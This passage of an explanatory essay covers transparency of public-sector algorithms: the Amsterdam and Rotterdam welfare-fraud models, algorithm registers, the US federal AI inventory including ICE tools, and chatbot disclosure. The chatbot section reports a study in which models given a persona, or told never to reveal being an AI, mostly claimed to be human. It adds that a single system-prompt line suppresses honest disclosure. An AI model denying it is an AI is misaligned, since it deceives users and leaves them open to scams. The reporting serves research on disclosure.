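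| The same counts from the pilot | The bias had changed direction |
| The city's test of its caseworkers | People and software made opposite mistakes |
| Replies to questions about cost | About €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte |

The finding about parents is probably the best argument for this kind of access. A city spokesperson confirmed that Amsterdam's bias analysis had not included whether applicants had children. The city could therefore have published all its test results without revealing the problem. Outsiders found it because they could choose which groups to compare.

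One weakness of the arrangement was that the journalists had to trust the city not to invent figures. They saw no sign that it had, and the totals largely agreed with internal reports. More worryingly, the city could not fully reproduce its earlier analysis. Its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, although they supported the same conclusions.

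The project file records objections that would not appear in a table of error rates, but that a councillor deciding whether to approve the pilot would have wanted to know about. The Participation Council, a committee of up to fifteen benefit recipients and their representatives, examined the plans in late 2021. In March 2022 it asked the city to stop, arguing that profiling every applicant was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city dropped some variables, including age, and carried on. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall could still hide unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Councillors first heard of the project in the month the city had planned to launch the pilot.

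### Rotterdam's model

Rotterdam's system did much more damage before outsiders could examine it. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to rank its about 30,000 welfare recipients by risk of fraud. Each year the city sent, on average, the thousand highest-ranked recipients to investigators. Even small errors could cost people part of their benefits or leave them with large debts to the city.

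Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published their investigation in March 2023. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than a hundred information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities the journalists contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. The city also gave them a list of the model's 315 inputs, the model's performance reports and the data scientists' handbook. After long negotiations, and facing a possible court case, it gave them the model itself.

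Rotterdam refused to release the training data for its welfare-fraud model and sent charts of the data instead. The charts' web file accidentally included the actual rows of data, without names or postcodes. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) presents the accident as a sign of how little most municipalities disclose on purpose.

Lighthouse Reports had both the model and the data, so it could run experiments. To isolate the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the dataset, changed everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely to be placed in the high-risk group. In a similar test, people with poor Dutch had 2.2 times the risk of people with good Dutch. When the journalists changed several characteristics together, a migrant mother was more than five times as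 likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

Rotterdam's performance reports showed that the model was only 50% better at finding fraud than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, lead author on the model-card proposal, reviewed the results for the journalists and called them "essentially random guessing". The code included a script to test whether the model over-selected certain groups, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

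The journalists never learned which people in the data had broken the rules, so they could not tell how often the model was wrong about each group. Lighthouse Reports therefore could not build the table it later built for Amsterdam. The model's higher scores for young people might reflect a real difference, but the training data give some reason for suspicion, because the data included only 52 people under 27, where a representative sample would have had about 880. A model file shows how a system treats different people, but finding out whom it treated wrongly also requires the outcomes of investigations.

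The model file also covers only one version. Rotterdam retrained the model every year, and the journalists had the version from 2020 and 2021. The city suspended the system in 2021, saying its own checks had found bias it could not remove. In 2023 it accepted the journalists' overall findings but declined to share details of the successor it was developing.

### Britain's fairness analysis

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses machine learning to look for fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances, which are loans to people waiting for their first benefit payment. In February 2024 it tested the system for fairness. The results became public only that December, when the Guardian reported on documents the department had released under the Freedom of Information Act.

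The analysis had found a "statistically significant outcome disparity", meaning the system wrongly picked out some groups more than others. The disparities concerned age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department blacked out which ages and nationalities fared worst, saying fraudsters might use the details. It had not yet tested for bias by race, sex or religion.

A reader of the British document therefore knows that harm is likely but not whom it affects or how badly. A member of parliament can use it to ask questions, but a claimant can't tell from it whether she was affected. Unlike the two Dutch cities, the department was still using its system when the story was published. It defended this as reasonable and proportionate, partly because a human makes the final decision.

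### What the registers contained

Amsterdam submitted Smart Check to the national Algorithm Register in spring 2023, before the pilot. The entry, titled *Researchworthiness*, is still public, and the city last changed it in September 2025. It gives the system's purpose, the kinds of data it used, the steps at which employees checked its advice, and an email address. A resident could learn from it that the system existed and whom to ask.

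The entry lists Smart Check as "Out of use", with an end date of September 2023, but the city has left its original case for the system in place, in the present tense. According to the entry, the model treats groups more equally than the existing method on almost all sensitive characteristics and assesses applications better than a staff member. The city also promised to determine after the pilot whether the new method was better for Amsterdammers, but the entry does not include the answer. A reader who relied on the entry would conclude that Amsterdam had scrapped a fair and effective system for no stated reason.

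Even the pilot's dates differ between sources. The entry gives April to July 2023, the city's research website gives April to August, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. Someone the city investigated that May could not tell from these records whether Smart Check had selected her.

Rotterdam's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Reexamining benefit recipients*, classifies the old model as a high-risk AI system that the city used from January 2017 to February 2022. The impact assessment field is empty. In an undated document, the city government, Gemeente Rotterdam, acknowledges that the quality of the fields in its own register needs to improve.

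The Guardian found in November 2024 that only nine records had been published under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, Britain's national scheme for disclosing public-sector algorithms, and none covered AI in the welfare system. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025.

No general law requires complete entries in either register. Britain launched its standard in 2021 and made it mandatory for central government departments in 2024 through government policy. The Dutch register opened in December 2022. Members of parliament have since pressed every ministry for a plan to register "impactful" algorithms as well as high-risk ones, and the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid (2025), the social affairs ministry, replied in June 2025. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites research by Nieuwenhuizen,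 who found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment.

The Dutch schema would limit what even a diligent official could disclose, because it has no separate field for training data or for attaching a model card. A city can put test results in a free-text box, as Amsterdam did with the favourable ones, but nobody independently checks what it writes there.

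### Floridi against Cath and Jansen

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched the first municipal AI registers in September 2020. The cities volunteered the information, and residents could look up what their city used AI for. The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the registers that year in an editorial, *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*, as an example other governments could learn from.

Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen replied in *Dutch Comfort* (2022). According to Peljto and colleagues' summary, they objected that the two cities had listed mostly uncontroversial systems and left out sensitive uses such as welfare-fraud detection and predictive policing. They also argued that praise for such registers encourages "ethics theater", a show of responsibility with little substance.

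Smart Check partly counters the first complaint, since Amsterdam did register a welfare-fraud system before the pilot. It makes the second look stronger, because the city advertised the successful tests in the entry and never added the unsuccessful one. The entry also did not lead the journalists to the story, because Lighthouse Reports had already asked for the files.

Floridi's side can still cite effects inside government. Nieuwenhuizen found that filling in a register entry makes civil servants consider whether a system is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks. She called registers a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". This is a real benefit, but outsiders cannot see it, and governments could get it without publishing anything.

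### Mapping from an entry

An entry might also be a useful starting point for people who know what to ask. de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, tested this in an unnamed Dutch city with eight participants: four municipal employees, two researchers from a municipal ombudsman's office and two people from civil society organisations. They chose the entry for Avola, software that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and advises caseworkers. Unlike Smart Check, it does not learn from past cases.

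The researchers first drew a map of the system from the entry and other documents. Six of the participants then added missing people, institutions and complaint routes, and marked what they could not understand. Finally, the researchers used the maps in a method from industrial safety engineering, which involves starting from a loss everyone wants to prevent and working out which failures of control could lead to it.

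One such loss was the wrongful denial of benefits. In the scenario the researchers built, Avola receives out-of-date personal data, a possibility that an ombudsman's researcher had raised. The caseworker trusts the result because the software "implements the law", and an eligible applicant gets nothing. She complains, but staff handle complaints one by one, so nobody notices that others have the same problem. The register entry stressed that a caseworker makes the final decision. A participant pointed out that the entry could not show the conditions under which caseworkers decide, such as time pressure or having to justify every departure from the software's advice.

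De Troya and colleagues identified this as a hazard. They did not find anyone the city had wrongly denied benefits, and they saw no evidence of rights violations in the city's internal impact assessment. But the assessment lacked detail on important points. When asked how it measured errors, the city had answered that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached". The public entry recorded only that the city had done the assessment.

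The entry also served some readers much better than others. Civil society staff used it to ask about software versions, incident reports and who had taken part in the assessments. The ombudsman's researchers wanted to know what happened to the citizen, and one of them thought the register gave an "illusion of explanatory power". With only eight participants and one system, the study can't show how often mapping would work. Its findings also depended on interviews and the unpublished assessment, so much of what it learned came from the project file.

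### Cost, privacy and gaming

One objection to publishing whole project files is the work involved. Lighthouse Reports spent eight months testing Smart Check, and city staff had to run the analyses. De Troya and colleagues describe municipalities that already struggle to complete their impact assessments. Requiring a file as large as Amsterdam's for every parking camera would waste time.

When a system decides whom to investigate, though, the city should do most of the work needed for disclosure anyway. Amsterdam had to test for bias and evaluate the pilot to decide whether to continue. Adding the results to the register entry would have taken an afternoon. Letting outsiders run new tests was the expensive part, and a city could reserve that for systems that can cause people to lose their income.

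Privacy is a stronger reason for caution. The rows leaked in Rotterdam described real people's lives, and those people may still be recognisable with their names removed. Amsterdam withheld the records and released totals, which were enough to reveal the reversal in the pilot and the bias against parents. Outsiders still have to trust the officials who run the tests, or send an auditor to watch.

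A 2025–2026 parliamentary paper of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, accepts that agencies may sometimes leave out risk indicators that fraudsters could manipulate, or withhold an algorithm altogether, if they can justify the exception. The risk of gaming justifies more secrecy for facts a claimant can hide, such as a roommate, than for her age, which she can't change and which was by far the most important factor in Rotterdam's model. It does little to justify the British redactions because, as with the invented city's table, fraudsters can't exploit error rates by group. It also doesn't apply to models a city has retired, since their scores are no longer used.

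A bigger difficulty is that access on this scale has so far depended on the goodwill of the organisation under scrutiny. Amsterdam opened its files when it believed it had good news to report. A city that suspected its system was unfair would have a strong reason to publish a tidy register entry and fight requests for further information.

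## The US federal AI inventory: disclosure by use case

US federal agencies have less choice about disclosure than Amsterdam had. The law requires most of them to publish a list of their AI uses every year, including uses they would rather not discuss. Each use case gets one spreadsheet row with a few dozen answers, much less than a project file contains.

President Trump ordered the first inventories in December 2020, and Congress required them by law two years later in the Advancing American AI Act. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, writes the questions and combines the agencies' answers into one public file.

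### What agencies must report

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* defines a use case as "the specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to serve an agency's mission. Agencies must report a use case from the planning stage, whether they built the AI or bought it. After they stop using the AI, they must list the use case as retired in one more inventory and may then drop it.

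The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventory, as are national security systems at other agencies and most basic and applied research. An agency may withhold an entry on legal grounds, such as the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, but not to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking or to avoid embarrassment.

For every entry, OMB's form has general questions about the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, its stage of development and so on. Whether an agency must answer anything about safeguards depends on a label that the agency chooses itself:

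| Label and stage | What the agency must add |
|---|---|
| High-impact, deployed | Nine answers, on testing, impact assessment, potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe, appeals and consultation |
| High-impact, still in planning or pilot | Nothing |
| Presumed high-impact but determined not | A written justification |
| Not high-impact | Nothing |

A use is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The output doesn't have to be the only basis, but an agency can argue that a score is just one factor among many, even if its staff nearly always follow it. OMB presumes that some kinds of use, such as many in law enforcement, are high-impact. The third label is for agencies that reject this presumption in a particular case.

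Agencies have a reason besides avoiding paperwork to choose a low label. They had until 3 April 2026 to put minimum safeguards in place for each high-impact use or end that use.

### Growth of 69% or 105%

Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, compared three years of the combined inventory. (A palimpsest is a manuscript that someone has scraped and written over, leaving traces of the old text.)

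| Inventory | Entries | Fields in the public file |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 10 |
| 2024 | 2,133 | 62 |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 36 |

Reports disagree about how much the list grew in 2025. OMB's first release of the 2024 inventory contained 1,757 uses from 37 agencies, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology. More submissions came in, and by 23 January 2025 OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* listed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* starts from 1,757 and calculates growth of 105%. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) starts from 2,133 and calculates 69%. The 69% figure is better because it compares two complete lists.

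Even 69% overstates the growth in actual use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 after it started reporting research projects it used to leave out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither the agency's strategy nor its use of AI had changed much. Without NASA, the list grew by 51%. Many entries also describe AI that is not in routine use. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses with enough information to tell were in planning or pilot stages, and that about 9% of all entries were for retired uses.

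An entry also doesn't show the scale of a system's use. OMB's form has no field for the number of employees who use a system, the number of decisions it influences or the number of people it affects. Because agencies don't have to report errors or complaints either, the inventory lacks both the numerator and the denominator for a rate of harm.

### Microsoft Copilot and other office tools

OMB wants to avoid separate entries for each office's routine use of AI, such as editing emails with a chatbot. In 2024, its form asked whether each use was one of 19 common commercial tasks. For 2025, OMB moved such tasks to a separate file, in which each agency answers once for all its offices. The file covers 20 tasks, including drafting documents, writing code and summarising long reports.

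In that file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot. They did not have to disclose which offices use it, what data employees give it or who checks the results. Government Executive counted 102 entries for specific uses of Copilot in the main inventory. But that inventory probably omits most everyday use, which is extensive. An OMB official said in April 2026 that more than three-quarters of the major agencies had given at least one big chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

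The new format makes year-on-year comparison harder too. The share of agencies that reported using commercial AI to summarise long reports rose from 39.0% to 86.7%. Das and colleagues think the rise is partly due to real adoption, but the new format probably contributed too, because one "yes" now covers a whole agency.

OMB's decision is mostly sensible, because thousands of entries about email would help almost no reader. The danger is in using an ordinary tool for sensitive work. For example, a benefits officer might ask a chatbot to summarise an appeal and get a summary that omits the doctor's letter. OMB's rules cover this case, since agencies must individually report any high-impact use of a commercial product, but an agency can report the use only if it knows what the officer is doing.

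### Matching records without identifiers

A reader has to find a use case in two inventories to learn what happened to it between them. OMB's guidance refers to a unique identifier that agencies must never reuse, but lets them delete the identifier column from the inventories they publish. The combined 2024 file has no identifier column. In 2025, 704 entries had no identifier, and the identifiers for the rest followed a different format from those in 2023.

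Das and colleagues therefore first linked entries from the same agency whose titles were identical or nearly so, which gave 1,162 pairs for 2024 and 2025. For the remaining entries, a program scored possible pairs by similarity, with a weight of 72% on the title, 20% on the description and 8% on the office. It then proposed the best set of one-to-one matches, and the lead researcher reviewed 186 of them by hand and accepted 170. The review was necessary because correct and incorrect matches could have similar scores. "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" were a correct match and scored 0.51, but "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" scored 0.48 despite being unrelated entries.

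The result was 1,332 matched pairs, or 62% of the 2024 entries. An unmatched entry might describe a use that the agency abandoned without reporting it as retired, or one that it renamed, merged or split.

*Triangulating Across US Federal AI Transparency Regimes* (Lurie, Fauser and colleagues, July 2026) faced the same difficulty on a larger scale. According to Das and colleagues' summary, it compared the inventory with two other kinds of federal disclosure: notices about databases of personal records, and requests for permission to collect information from the public. One system might appear in all three, but this is hard to tell because the records have no shared identifiers and differ in scope, and the inventory comes out once a year.

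### Uses that left the top category

The 2024 inventory had two labels for sensitive uses, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", which the Trump administration merged into "high-impact" for 2025. Of the matched uses, 272 had one or both of the old labels. Agencies classified 228 of these as high-impact in 2025, 16 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, and 28 as not high-impact. So 44 of the 272, or about one in six, fell outside the category for which agencies are asked about safeguards.

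Brookings did its own matching, using only agency and name, and got nearly the same result. About 85% of the sensitive uses it could match kept a high-impact label. Agencies downgraded 32, including software for triaging threats at FBI field offices.

Neither study can follow every case. Das and colleagues' matched pairs omit 79 of the 351 rights- or safety-impacting uses in the 2024 inventory. The sources also disagree about whether the test became narrower. Brookings says the old category covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which is broader than serving as a principal basis. Das and colleagues say the old definition already used the words "principal basis".

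A downgrade may be right, since the agency may have changed how it uses the software or been too cautious in 2024. Readers need the agency's reasons to judge. The rules require an agency to justify moving a use to the presumed category, but not moving it all the way down to "not high-impact", even though that is the larger downgrade. Agencies gave no reason for 18 of the 28 uses they moved all the way down.

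The required justifications were often uninformative too. Agencies wrote 109 in 2025, with only 69 distinct texts among them. The Department of Justice used one sentence, a negated version of OMB's definition, for all 32 of its uses labeled "presumed high-impact but determined not". One of these was LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial service for looking people up, which the department had labeled "rights-impacting" in 2024. It described Accurint's outputs in the same words in both years. The department left the question about an impact assessment blank in 2024 and no longer had to answer it in 2025.

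In other justifications, agencies gave real arguments, though seldom complete ones. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) noted that travellers can decline its face matching at airline check-in. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wrote that investigators could use another tool's results only as leads, but did not explain how they weigh a match against other evidence. The Department of Energy wrote in several entries that it had not yet determined the impact, which seems more like a reason to postpone the decision than to choose the lower label.

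The presumed category had one benefit. Agencies placed 44 uses there that they had classified in 2024 as neither rights- nor safety-impacting. For those uses, readers could see for the first time that the AI operates in a sensitive area, and agencies had to give some reason for omitting the safeguards.

The labels are also inconsistent. The Justice Department has two entries for PATTERN, software that estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend. The Office of Justice Programs, one of the department's research and grant-making arms, classified the software as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons, which holds the prisoners, did not.

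### Answers that disappeared

Some information disappeared because OMB stopped asking for it. In 2024 agencies had to report, for sensitive uses, whether the AI could act without direct human involvement, whether people could opt out, and what the agency had done to detect and reduce differences in performance between demographic groups. The 2025 form drops these questions and adds new ones about operator training and fail-safes. The question about demographic groups is probably the worst loss for anyone looking for the kind of harm in the welfare example, but even in 2024 OMB did not ask for a table of errors by group.

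Other answers disappeared even though the question stayed on the form. Das and colleagues looked at four questions that agencies had to answer about the same uses in both years. The Justice Department supplied 89% of the answers that were new in 2025, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounted for 84% of the answers that disappeared. A change in an entry may therefore reflect how a department filled in the form that year more than a change in the AI.

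In 2024, for example, the VA listed the patient data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score, including diagnoses, laboratory results and social history, and disclosed that the model used race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status. In 2025 it left the questions about data, demographic variables and personal information blank, although there is no sign in the inventory that the score had changed.

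Agencies also gave incomplete answers to the nine safeguard questions. By Brookings' count, more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. Agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 such uses, 94 of them at the VA, and reported established training for operators in only 18.1% of cases. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that the VA might be taking as much care as before without publishing the details, but that the gaps made her much less confident that it was. According to Das and colleagues, the VA completed its answers for most of these uses after the April deadline and moved the others to categories that don't require them.

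### Mobile Fortify

Homeland Security's inventory matters more than most because its agencies use AI to decide whom to stop, search or deport. The department published its 2025 list on 28 January 2026, amid protests over immigration raids in Minneapolis. Hendrix (2026), in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, counted 238 entries. The department classified 55 as high-impact, 49 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be, and 134 as not high-impact.

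The best-known entry was Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares a person's face or fingerprints with government records and gives immigration agents the names and dates of birth of possible matches. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using it on 20 May 2025, according to a copy of its record in the DHS AI Explorer, an unofficial website. The public learned of the app five weeks later from 404 Media's *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*, which was based on leaked emails. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* dates the story to 26 June. DHS did not add the app to its inventory until January 2026, eight months after ICE began using it.

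By then, journalists had established most of the important facts:

| What the public learned | Main source |
|---|---|
| ICE uses the app in the field | Leaked emails, June 2025 |
| The app draws on State Department, FBI, border and state records | User manuals seen by 404 Media |
| People cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps their photos for 15 years | An internal document that 404 Media obtained |
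| The app misidentified one woman twice during a raid | 404 Media's reporting |
| The Japanese company NEC supplies the face recognition | The inventory, January 2026 |
| ICE had no completed impact assessment, no established fail-safe and no appeal process | The inventory, January 2026 |

404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* is based on the manuals. Its *You Can’t Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE’s Facial Recognition App* is based on the internal document and relied mainly on public records requests. 404 Media also reported the misidentification, as Hendrix recounts.

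The inventory did identify the app's vendor. Reporters had wondered about this since the first story, and Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* credits the disclosure with settling the question. The answers about safeguards, which FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) describes, are more valuable. ICE admitted that it was using face recognition on people without having identified the potential impacts or given them a way to contest the result. A journalist with a leaked manual could have suspected this but would have struggled to prove it. The inventory contains this admission only because the department classified the app as high-impact.

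The app has two entries, one for ICE and one for CBP. CBP owns and operates the AI models, while ICE's agents see only the results, so ICE refers readers to CBP's entry for details of the models. Separate entries make sense because the agencies use the app differently, but a reader who found only ICE's would miss those details.

The inventory might not have included the app. In February 2025 the department's inspector general found that the department had initially left 66 uses out of its mandatory reporting, including the face recognition system ICE used at the time, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, also found incomplete or inaccurate data in fifteen of the twenty agency inventories it reviewed in 2023.

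### ELITE

The entry for ELITE, a tool from the data-analysis company Palantir, shows how little an entry can reveal when an agency classifies a use case as not high-impact. The Department of Homeland Security wrote that the tool uses generative AI to help ICE officers extract addresses from documents such as warrants and criminal records. It determined that ELITE was not high-impact because its outputs "are limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for significant decisions.

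The user guide, which 404 Media obtained, describes a more ambitious tool. According to Hendrix's summary, ELITE maps potential deportation targets and provides a dossier on each, including a confidence score for the person's address. It draws on data from the Department of Health and Human Services, among other sources. Agents can use the map to find neighbourhoods with many targets.

If the guide is accurate, ELITE helps agents decide where to look as well as find addresses, and a wrong address could send them to the wrong family's door. That seems like a significant effect, though the department could argue that ELITE only helps to find the address and an officer still decides whom to arrest. Friedler thinks the "principal basis" test makes little technical sense, because most consequential systems inform a human decision. She told FedScoop it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part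 of the decision-making process. Under the current test, Amsterdam could have argued that Smart Check wasn't high-impact either, since it only selected people for investigation.

The lower label exempted the department from all nine safeguard questions about ELITE, but the department still had to explain the label, and critics could compare that explanation with the leaked guide. If the department had simply classified ELITE as not high-impact, critics would have had no official reasoning to dispute.

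### Hurricane Score and the July revision

In July 2026, three months after the safeguards deadline, Homeland Security published a revised inventory. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version and found that the department had generally filled in the missing answers about safeguards but had also deleted some existing answers.

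CBP downgraded its identity-checking tool, Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity, from high-impact to the presumed category. It gave no justification and erased its earlier answers about safeguards. ICE had listed a licence plate reader as deployed but moved it back to the pilot stage, again without explanation, and deleted every safeguard answer. As Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, acknowledged, those answers had all been "in progress". Deleting them therefore removed little information about the safeguards, but it did remove the evidence that ICE had been using the tool without finishing the safeguards. The department also removed AskTSA, a Transportation Security Administration assistant, from the inventory.

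Bowman also praised the department for revising its inventory during the year. The department justified one downgrade, of a visa-screening database, in writing. It also upgraded a TSA screening tool, Answer Engine, to high-impact and described its safeguards, which Bowman said had made the inventory "more honest". He called ICE's entry for a translation service a model of good disclosure that listed the vendor, the risks and the steps taken to reduce them. But the entry also showed that ICE had been using the service, including in immigration interviews, for a year before listing it as deployed.

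Bowman's colleague Quinn Anex-Ries thought other agencies could learn from the mid-year update. He also asked what had happened between April and July to the high-impact uses whose safeguards were still missing from the inventory at the deadline. Under OMB's rules, the department should have stopped using any that did not comply.

The revision listed four uses as newly retired, including Hurricane Score. ICE had used this software since 2019 on people it monitors in the community while their immigration cases proceed. It rated each person's risk of absconding from one to five, with five the highest. Officers could consider the score when deciding how closely to supervise someone.

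ICE had already rewritten its inventory entry before it retired the software. In the 2024 entry, ICE listed false positives and bias as sources of error, included country of origin among the demographic variables, and reported an established process for contesting the result. In the 2025 entry, it listed only false positives, omitted country of origin, and said that the law precluded an appeal. ICE did not explain these changes. The public record doesn't show whether it removed country of origin from the model or only from the description, a difference that matters a great deal to people under ICE supervision.

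The department also gave no reason for retiring Hurricane Score. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings guessed that it hadn't helped in the way ICE intended. ICE has to list the software as retired in only one more annual inventory and can then remove the entry.

Das and colleagues recommend persistent identifiers, a public log of changes to entries and questions, and an explanation whenever a use moves into or out of the high-impact category. They also recommend that OMB distinguish questions an agency ignored from questions that no longer applied. These reforms would take little work. Agencies across the government would have had to write 44 explanations for the matched uses that left the top category in 2025. Identifiers and a change log would also have let readers follow the revisions to Hurricane Score without comparing old spreadsheets.

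### Registers in other countries

Despite its gaps, the US inventory requests more information than most. In *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, Das and Guha (2026) collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries from national registers and international collections. To compare the schemas, they reduced the different questions to 23 common fields.

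Every register gives a system's name and the organisation responsible for it, and most include a description and the stage of development. Questions that would help someone challenge a system are much rarer. Only the American schema covers appeals. Only the American and Dutch schemas cover risks, and only the American and French ones cover external evaluation.

The American schema covers 21 of the 23 fields, but on average agencies complete only 54.9% of the fields, the lowest rate in the comparison. Argentina and Singapore have complete records, but their schemas cover only five and eight fields, respectively. Comparing completion rates alone would therefore favour the registers that require the least information. A half-empty American record still contains more than a full Argentine one, and its blanks can be informative. A journalist can ask the VA why it left a required answer about potential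 impacts empty, but Argentina's schema doesn't include that question.

The comparison also casts doubt on whether any register is complete. Das and Guha checked whether national registers and an international collection maintained for the EU listed the same systems. For the Netherlands, they could confirm only nine matches between 1,507 national records and 168 in the collection. Different names and definitions probably explain part of this, and Das and Guha may have missed some matches, but neither list can be treated as a complete count of government AI.

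Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 systems, which came from 42 of the government's more than 200 institutions. About 86% were for use by government employees, and departments mostly described them in terms of efficiency. The register contained little about how staff learn to use the systems or when they may overrule them.

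One entry covers software that Canada's border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The software draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. But a traveller couldn't tell from the entry whether an officer may ignore a flag or must search her.

The register also has no entry named Chinook, a tool that immigration officials use to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. Lawyers and researchers have raised concerns about it for years. The immigration department may have left it out or listed it under another name. Either way, an applicant who searches the register for Chinook to learn what it did with her application would find nothing.

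## Chatbots: disclosure by interaction

Someone who talks to a chatbot can read all its replies to her, which is far more than a visa applicant in Canada can find out about Chinook. But she may not know that she is talking to software, and she can't see whether other people get similar replies. A notice can inform her that the chatbot is an AI, and a company's statistics across many conversations can show how common an experience like hers is.

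### Asking a chatbot whether it is human

California's BOT Act has required some notices of this kind since 2019, and the EU's AI Act contains a similar duty. Companies often put a label on the screen. Character.AI, for example, whose users chat with invented characters, displays "This is A.I." in small type. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disclosure by Design* that a business building on someone else's model can leave the label out, and that a phone call has no screen to put it on. They want the model itself to say that it is an AI whenever a user directly asks. The model could still play a character, so a companion bot could answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?", which is a question about its role, but not to "Are you a human?"

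To see how close existing models come to this, they tested six in text, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 and a model from the voice company Hume. They combined 20 ways of asking the question with 35 system prompts and repeated each combination ten times, for 7,000 tests per model. GPT-4o and Hume's model also accept speech, so the researchers asked them the questions in six synthetic voices too. GPT-4o graded the replies, and an evasive answer counted as a failure. Two of the researchers checked 200 of the grades and disagreed with two.

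| Instructions to the model | How often the text models admitted being an AI |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Almost always, except Hume's |
| Be Jane, who is 20 | Less than half the time, for most models |
| Be Jane, and never break character | Less often still |
| Be Jane, and never say you are an AI | Less than 1.5% of the time, for every model |

The second row is the most worrying because it involves no intent to deceive. A shop that calls its support bot Jane to sound friendly may end up with a bot that claims to be human. The last row shows that deliberate deception takes little effort. When one instruction forbade the models to disclose being an AI, they disclosed it less than 25% of the time, even after the researchers added an instruction to always do so when asked.

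The voice results followed no clear pattern. GPT-4o disclosed that it was an AI more often in speech than in text, while Hume's model did so more often in speech under some instructions and in text under others. Developers therefore can't assume that a phone version will behave like the text version they tested. The study covered only single questions in English, and models released since then may do better.

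A user who asks whether she is talking to an AI and gets an honest answer can withhold her bank details, check the advice elsewhere or ask for a human. But she has to think of asking. Gausen and colleagues mention scammers who clone a relative's voice and demand a ransom, and a frightened parent is unlikely to ask whether the voice is an AI. The researchers reply that scammers would have to risk being asked or put work into suppressing the honest answer. At present, scammers can suppress it with one sentence in a system prompt, so the reply holds only if developers train models to resist such instructions.

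Even if a chatbot always told users that they were talking to an AI, the notice would not give an auditor any data on what happened in their conversations. A companion app with a million users would show the same notice to someone who wants a recipe and to someone whom the bot encourages to stop taking her medication, and neither conversation would produce a record that anyone else could see. An auditor could pose as a user and check whether the notice appears, much as Gausen and colleagues did, but she would only get a failure rate for her own test questions. She still wouldn't know how many real businesses give their bots a persona, or how many customers the bots have fooled.

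### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI published figures of the other kind on 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of three kinds of trouble. The company gave percentages but no total number of users. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* worked out the number of people from ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users:

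| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Unhealthy emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person may show several signs, so their figures can't be added up. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

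To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what counts as a sign of each problem and what makes a good reply. External mental health experts reviewed its definitions. The company then used a detection system to flag conversations in real ChatGPT traffic.

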